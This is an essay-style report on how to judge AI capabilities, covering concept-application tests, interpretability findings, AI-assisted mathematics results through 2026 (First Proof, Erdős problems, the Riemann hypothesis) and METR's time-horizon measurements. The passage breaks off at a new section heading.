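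Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write a new example under certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged across the seven models using the paper's detailed results.

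| Concepts | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The overall error rates were about 28% for classifying and 40% for each of the other tasks. The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that random guessing would score 1.

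*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling for making the results harder to interpret. Its author also halves the writing and editing figures, which the researchers had not doubled, and so understates those errors. The post's more serious objection is that people, too, memorise definitions they can't apply. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't test any people.

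Evidence suggests that people can have a similar gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes people with certain clinical profiles who can correctly identify what someone else believes but fail to use that knowledge to predict what happens socially. Such cases may be unusual, and the models' gap could well be larger than most people's. Nobody can say how much larger without a human error rate on the same tasks.

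The table also suggests that some of the errors had little to do with the concepts. The models were best at classifying game theory examples and worst at writing them. Some of the writing tasks required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). A model that understood the concept could still fail by repeating a number or making an arithmetic error. For psychological biases, three psychologists classified Reddit posts and their majority view counted as correct, but experts can disagree about such cases.

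Another of the paper's tests needed no answer key. The researchers asked models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate query which was which. GPT-4o's later answers contradicted what it had written 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But o3-mini was still inconsistent in another test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. Its grades were wrong about a third of the time by the researchers' standard.

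These results are good evidence that users could infer little from a correct definition about whether a model of 2024 or early 2025 could apply the concept. They don't show how often newer models have the same problem. Newer models still apply some concepts much better than others. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), the open model Gemma4-31B solved 80% of the grid puzzles about centres but 44% of those about sameness and difference.

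### Human methods and human standards

Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one, however well the model performs.

Addition is their main example. A system that looks up every sum in a giant table of memorised answers is not competent at addition, because it can't do a sum that isn't in the table. A network that has learned a general algorithm is competent, even if no person adds that way. A large enough test can distinguish the two without anyone looking inside them. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many for any model to store, so a system that can reliably add pairs chosen at random must be using some method other than lookup.

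One objection is that human thought is the only sure standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with human abilities. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for abilities that researchers use as a starting guide without requiring everything they find to match. If reasoning by definition required neurons, a computer could never reason, and experiments on the question would be pointless. Millière and Rathkopf therefore recommend comparing the procedures that people and models use, regardless of what each is made of.

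This is a good reply to anyone who would make humanlike methods part of the definition of competence. Predicting what a model will do still requires caution, because a model that uses different methods from a person may have gaps that a person with the same successes would not have. That is a reason to test it on a wider range of tasks, but not to discount the tasks it has already done well.

People can also set the standard too high by defining psychological abilities by the human case while exaggerating how good humans are at them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for this in a 2013 paper on comparisons between species. Anthropofabulation differs from mechanistic chauvinism, which concerns how a system gets its answers rather than how the ability is defined or how well a system has to perform to have it.

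The remedy is to measure people on the same task. People failed most of the hardest letter-string puzzles in Lewis and Mitchell's study, so a model that also failed them was not failing at something people find easy. Human results don't always make models look better. People also miss errors in predictable sentences, but van Duijn and colleagues think GPT-4's drop from 51% to 13% on the decoding task is much too large to be consistent with robust understanding.

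### What researchers can learn from inside the network

Behavioural tests can show that a system has some method without revealing what it is. Researchers can sometimes identify the method by studying the network directly, and arithmetic is one of the few areas where they have described it in detail.

Some small networks trained to add hours on a clock treat each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A person would more likely add 9 and 5 to get 14 and then subtract 12. The network's method is unfamiliar, but it works for every pair of numbers, including pairs not in the training data. This is a real example of competence that a mechanistic chauvinist would dismiss.

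Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin and colleagues, as summarised by van Duijn and colleagues, found that they use a "bag of heuristics", in which many parts of the network each handle a narrow numerical pattern. For example, suppose that for 36 + 59 one part favours answers between 90 and 100, and another favours answers that end in 5. Together they would select 95, although neither part can add.

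A model like this doesn't fit either side of Millière and Rathkopf's contrast. It can do sums it has never seen, which a lookup table can't, but it has no single procedure that works for all numbers. When it answers at once, it should therefore be less reliable on numbers that its patterns cover poorly. If it writes out each step or uses a calculator, the whole system may have a general method even though the network alone does not.

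Findings of this kind need careful checking, because a pattern that researchers extract from a network may play little or no part in its answers. Millière and Rathkopf warn that people may then read human ideas into the network. The best check is to change the pattern and see whether the answers change.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small network, only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but they could work out the position of the pieces from the numbers inside it. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. This is strong evidence that it used an internal representation of the board to choose its moves.

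An experiment like this can establish which method a network uses on a narrow task, but not whether that method should be called understanding, since people who agree about the mechanism may still use the word differently.

### Disputes about words and disputes about behaviour

When two people disagree about whether a system understands, it helps to ask whether they also disagree about what it will do. Searle stipulated that the person in the room gives fluent answers, so people who disagree about whether the room understands Chinese expect the same answers from it, and no test could settle the matter. Much of the dispute over whether models have knowledge or only "instrumental knowledge" is like this. It may matter for how people think about minds, but a user deciding whether to rely on the next answer does not need to settle it.

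The octopus story is different because Bender and Koller expected the octopus's replies to reveal that it didn't understand. If someone says that a model "doesn't really understand" and means that it will fail in certain situations, they are making a prediction that others can test once they know which situations.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes one such test, which concerns theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In a standard puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could solve this puzzle. But when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often still answered that she expected chocolate. Ullman concluded that models probably had no theory of mind.

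Pi and colleagues suspected that many of these errors came from the model's poor grasp of what "transparent" implies. If so, the model should do better when the story says outright that the person can see what is in the bag. That sentence should help much less if the model can't represent beliefs at all. When the researchers spelled out such facts, many of the errors disappeared. This doesn't prove that the model had a theory of mind like a person's, but it suggests that stating such facts in a prompt can help.

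Researchers can also replace the vague question of whether a model "knows" a city with one about how the model behaves. In another study that van Duijn and colleagues describe, models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

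Someone who looked only at the ordinary routes would have overestimated how well these models could cope with a closed road. The same study trained two models on Othello, one on random games and one on human championship games. Only the model trained on random games passed the tests of whether it had a coherent picture of the game. Random play probably reaches many more positions than sensible play, just as sensible taxi routes leave out much of what a driver could do. To predict what such a model will do in an unusual situation, it is more useful to know how many of the possible positions or routes its training covered than to decide whether to call what it has learned understanding.

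## Research mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Experts or software can usually check whether a proof is valid, so mistaken judgments about AI are discovered sooner in mathematics than in most subjects. In October 2025, people at OpenAI credited a model with discoveries it had not made. Within a year, models had solved problems that most forecasters had expected to stay open for decades.

### Erdős problems in late 2025

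Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

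Weil had mistaken a literature search for discovery. But people who concluded that GPT-5 had done nothing useful underestimated it, because it had found papers that the list's maintainer had missed.

A few weeks later, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved, without human help, Erdős problem 124, which had been open for almost 30 years. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025), Bloom was impressed that nobody had intervened, but he pointed out that the solution was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data. The article also quotes a commentator who calls the result a weaker version of the problem. A Lean check guarantees that a proof is correct for the statement as written in Lean, but not that the statement is the one Erdős had in mind or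 that it was hard to prove.

Credit for part of Erdős problem 367 is harder to assign, because three mathematicians and two AI systems contributed. Wouter van Doorn proposed an argument that depended on one unproved identity. Terence Tao gave the identity to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in ten minutes. Tao then rewrote its overcomplicated proof, and Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to formalize the result in Lean.

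Experts were cautious that winter. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto (2026) points out in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this view was obsolete by May. In February, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026) quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer as calling mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a model producing a genuinely new idea.

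### The First Proof tests

Hairer and ten other mathematicians had just started First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. They released the first ten problems in February 2026. In the organisers' trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think offered proofs for all ten, of which two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet*. OpenAI spent a week on the problems with an unreleased model and thought six of its ten solutions were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one.

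OpenAI's model had also received feedback from human experts. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could then judge how much of the work the AI had done.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, which the organisers ran themselves. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four systems built on public models had 24 hours to solve them without human help. Two or three experts from a group of thirty marked each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A correct proof could not fail because of poor writing or missing citations.

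The four systems produced 39 solutions to the ten problems rather than 40, because of a technical fault. The editors passed 17, judged that three needed major revisions and rejected 19. Seven of the problems had a passing solution from at least one system, while the best single system passed on six. The figure of seven combines the best results of four systems, much as pass@4 combines four attempts.

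The table also includes a third test, from October 2026. The results come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the information about the models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| Test | System | Main model | Problems solved out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 (one answer lost) |
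| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (five answers withheld) |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

### What the June solutions were like

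The best solution in June was ProofCouncil's answer to whether a particular equation with random noise can have more than one stable long-run pattern of behaviour. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved it in a different way, with a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

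Other successes stayed closer to published work. Richard Schwartz had proved a conjecture about paper Möbius bands after about four years of intermittent work, and he contributed a variant of it. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Some solutions copied his terms and even his labels without citing him. The results show that the systems could adapt a difficult argument to a new setting, but not that they could have invented it.

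Referees often found that the failed solutions proved routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest ones. Sometimes a system wrote that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain the claim. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that isn't in it and that was essentially the statement to be proved. Non-experts can easily overestimate such solutions, because the parts they can follow are the ones most likely to be right.

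The organisers had first tried the problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. No model solved any of the ten that ended up in the test. As in other tests built around models' failures, this screening could make the scores too low as a guide to typical problems. However, the organisers dropped only two candidates at this stage, both because the answer was close to published work. If they had kept those two and ProofCouncil had solved both, its score would have risen only from 6 out of 10 to 8 out of 12. Asking contributors for problems that needed a nonstandard insight probably did more to make the test hard than the screening did.

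News coverage made the systems look worse than the test did. Scientific American reported the result as a school grade in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Nature's headline was *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, although no people took the test. Each contributor had already solved one problem in their own field, taking from a few hours to several months, so humans had a perfect score by design. Few mathematicians could solve ten problems from ten fields in 24 hours. The Nature article itself, by Castelvecchi (2026), is more careful. He points out that the rules excluded unreleased systems, and quotes Williams as saying that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

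### The October test

In October, each of ten new problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if its lost answer in June counts as correct, which the organisers thought plausible. Because the ten problems were different each time, a gain of two could also be partly luck. The fall in cost is clearer, since running OpenAI's model on all ten problems cost $117 in June and $36 in October.

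A harness didn't always help. ProofCouncil, which uses several models and cost $1,888, beat GPT-6 Astra working alone, but MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did by itself. In June, the UCLA harness had cost $4,799 and produced passing solutions to no more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did alone.

Wrong answers lost marks in October, so the systems had a reason to decline to answer. Anthropic's Siege withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. Citations had improved but were still weak. Referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

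Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution. Reviewers considered it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. An estimate of AI's mathematical ability based on Humanize in October 2026 would have been at least ten months out of date.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026, before the second First Proof test, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that a certain grid-like arrangement was close to the best possible, so that for any δ > 0, however small, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. The model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0.

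The result counts as a discovery, although some of its ingredients were not new. Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying the models are very good at combining existing things. Many human discoveries also combine existing tools, and nobody had found this combination in 80 years.

Many people took the announcement as evidence that the new model could do something earlier ones couldn't. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* disputes this, because the mathematician Xiao Ma had got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public. Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas and had it develop one of them. If the older model could do this, people had been underestimating it since its release.

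Ma's hint was more valuable than it looks. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so anyone working on it would probably have tried to prove it. Knowing that it was false kept the model from wasting effort on a proof, and knowing that someone had succeeded gave it a reason not to give up. The experiment also took place after the announcement, when information about the solution might have been online. So it shows that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could find the argument with a little help, but not that it would have done so unaided.

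To find out whether the ability was new, researchers would have to give both models the same prompt, tools and budget, without access to anything published after the discovery. They would also need to run each model many times, because one success is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

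Suppose an old model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a new one once in 20. The old model has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and the new one has a 64% chance in only 20. If each company announced a single success without the number of attempts, the two models would look equally capable. Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that the new model made such discoveries easier. That is a claim about the success rate per attempt, so testing it requires knowing the number of attempts.

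Researchers would also have to count the old model's failures, because even 100 in a row would let them say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%. They would have to vary the hint too, for example by telling the model that the conjecture is false, that someone has settled it, or nothing.

Finally, outsiders would need to know how many other problems OpenAI had tried. A company that tries 1,000 problems and announces the one it solves has shown that its model can make a discovery, but not that it often does.

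### A random sample of conjectures

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers to avoid selecting successes. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each one first. If it failed, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro tried, with the earlier attempts as context.

The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, covering about 62% of the conjectures. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these answers, or about 105. No experts checked the answers, so the true success rate could be lower. An attempt typically cost under $2.

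The success rate also depends on what counts as solving a conjecture. A model classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Some were very simple, such as a graph with a single point. Many authors would probably have excluded such cases if they had thought of them, so these counterexamples refuted the wording of the conjecture but not the idea behind it. Counterexamples from GPT-6 Astra Pro usually took more work. It also solved conjectures that the earlier models had left unresolved, but it had their partial work to build on, so this doesn't prove that only the newer model could have solved them.

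Most of these conjectures were only months old, and few people can have tried to solve them. The result is good evidence that AI systems can answer many questions that mathematicians leave open in ordinary papers, but it doesn't indicate how well the models would do on problems that have resisted experts for decades.

### The famous problems of autumn 2026

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to solve two of them.

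The first was the Navier–Stokes problem. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September, hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach that he and Alpöge had developed over months. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If the approach was copied, the result is weaker evidence of the model's originality, because carrying out a promising approach takes less originality than finding one.

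On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried 4,000 problems, so its model had results on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems it tried. It supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. It had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal in frontier mathematics.

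The 6% success rate is far below the 62% in the random sample, but OpenAI's list consisted of major open problems. AI systems had ranked 500 of them as the most important, and the model had results on 90 of those. Each result used on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so most didn't need a huge number of agents. OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, which had been missing in May, so the release is much better evidence of how often the model succeeds.

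One of the October results concerned the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the function's important zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by roughly x^θ at most. For x = 10²⁴, the new result limits the error to about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

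Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and other programs checked the steps. The Lean community certified the proof within a day. People have since shortened it to 300,000 lines or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

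thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that this result differs from earlier ones because people had named the problem in advance as a test of very capable AI. Nobody could now say that a company had just picked a famous problem that happened to suit its model. This is a good answer to the charge of selection, but it leaves open how much a model could do alone. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work toward a promising analogy, and that Claude had then far outpaced him.

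### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts of AI progress, including his own, with what happened. One of his measures is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet the best score at the end of 2025 already exceeded his forecast for the end of 2026. The table adds forecasts from thezvi and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

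| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | Best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10% chance that AI solves another Millennium problem by the end of the year | 20 November 2026 |
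| Tao, autumn 2026 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050 | 20 November 2026 |
| Forecasters, one week before the proof | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | 20 November 2026 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Their 10% forecast was not necessarily a mistake, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The survey's error is harder to excuse, because half of the researchers gave a date at least 28 years too late. Many forecasts underestimated progress, but they are not independent evidence of a general bias, because a single unexpected speed-up would have caused all of these errors.

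Todd gives several reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He hadn't fully appreciated that, with steady progress, a benchmark score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20% just as easily. He also thought there might be a large gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That was a sensible doubt about what the benchmark measured, but the gap turned out to be small.

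Some people expected this, or expected too much. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon solve major open problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy". Todd found that company leaders were often slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Weil's October 2025 claim was false when he made it, but people who concluded from his mistake that models could only look up old solutions were wrong about what would happen within months.

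### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that models had solved important open problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Famous problems are landmarks because solving one usually takes a new idea, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. If companies compete to produce the most answers, they may leave no time for this, or for crediting the people whose work the models used.

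The medallists' argument is about construct validity. A mathematician who solves a famous problem can usually explain why the solution works, so the solution is good evidence of understanding. With an AI system, people may get a correct proof before anyone can explain it. The argument is a reason not to measure progress in mathematics by counting proofs, though it doesn't cast doubt on the proofs themselves.

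The Riemann proof confirmed part of their concern. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. But both were reacting to millions of lines of code that had just come out, and Defector reports that Fields medallists have since begun to understand the argument.

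It is also too early to say that AI proofs contain no new ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October result on the zeta function combined many things people had already toyed with, but that the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The example shows that mathematicians can accept a proof that none of them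 fully grasps, but not that they would be content if most proofs were like that.

Nobody has a good test of the other abilities that mathematicians value. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do this. Jenne and colleagues found that the models rarely introduced their own definitions. This is weak evidence of a limit, because a short answer to a given conjecture seldom needs a new definition.

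The search for record-breaking elliptic curves shows the difference between finding an answer and explaining it. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians study the points on them whose coordinates are fractions, and can combine known points to make new ones. A curve's rank is the number of independent points of infinite order needed, along with the finitely many points of finite order, to generate all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

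Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) reports that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to reach 30 on 20 August 2026 and 31 three days later. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* prints the fairly simple prompt, which asked for a curve and 30 independent points on it. Anyone with the right software can check such an answer, however the model found it.

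The 31 independent points prove only that one elliptic curve has a rank of at least 31. They don't explain why its rank is so high or whether ranks have a limit, so it would be a mistake to credit Claude with a new theory of elliptic curves based on these results alone. The lack of an explanation also isn't evidence that Claude looked for one and failed, because the prompt asked only for a curve and its points.

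## From checkable questions to open-ended work

A mathematician can usually find out whether a proof is right, but a manager may never learn whether a different plan would have worked better. People who judge AI by one of these kinds of work may misjudge it on the other, expecting too much of its plans or too little of its proofs. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call frontier models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

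Training explains part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. A program can mark thousands of proofs or pieces of code, but it can't mark a choice of research direction the same way, because the results may take months to appear and experts may still disagree about them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning has therefore helped most in coding and mathematics.

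Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a program can mark, so most benchmarks test what training improves most. Their scores therefore tend to overstate how good a model is at other work. In November 2026, METR reported on some tasks that require more judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America adds that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

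A model can also do badly at work that is easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's agents worked on its researchers' tasks without help, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. The tasks may have differed in length as well as kind, so these figures don't show what made the coding harder.

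In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and checking a result takes little more than a clock. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. In results from July 2026, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and were improving at hard-to-score tasks too.

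### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

To find it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Each model then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks the results. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

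METR then fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. A higher α means a stronger model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β), which is always shorter.

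Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four. If both estimates are right, its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so the curve predicts that it will complete about 94% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another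 third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives such a model the same kind of task every day may therefore see it succeed almost every time or almost never.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in much the same way. That supports using the 50% horizon to track progress, but the shorter 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

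### Longer tasks and wider uncertainty

Kinniment and colleagues report that the 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed new tasks because the best models had begun to solve the hardest of the old ones. A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee (2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*) that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

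Good long tasks are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take weeks away from their jobs. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Longer tasks also tend to depend on other people and on changing goals, which makes success harder to define and slower to measure.

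These wide intervals can mislead forecasters. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

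The human times may also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions about them. If every human time were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing how fast horizons grow. An error that affected only the long tasks could change the growth rate, for instance if METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest programmers. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

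### Benchmark tasks and real work

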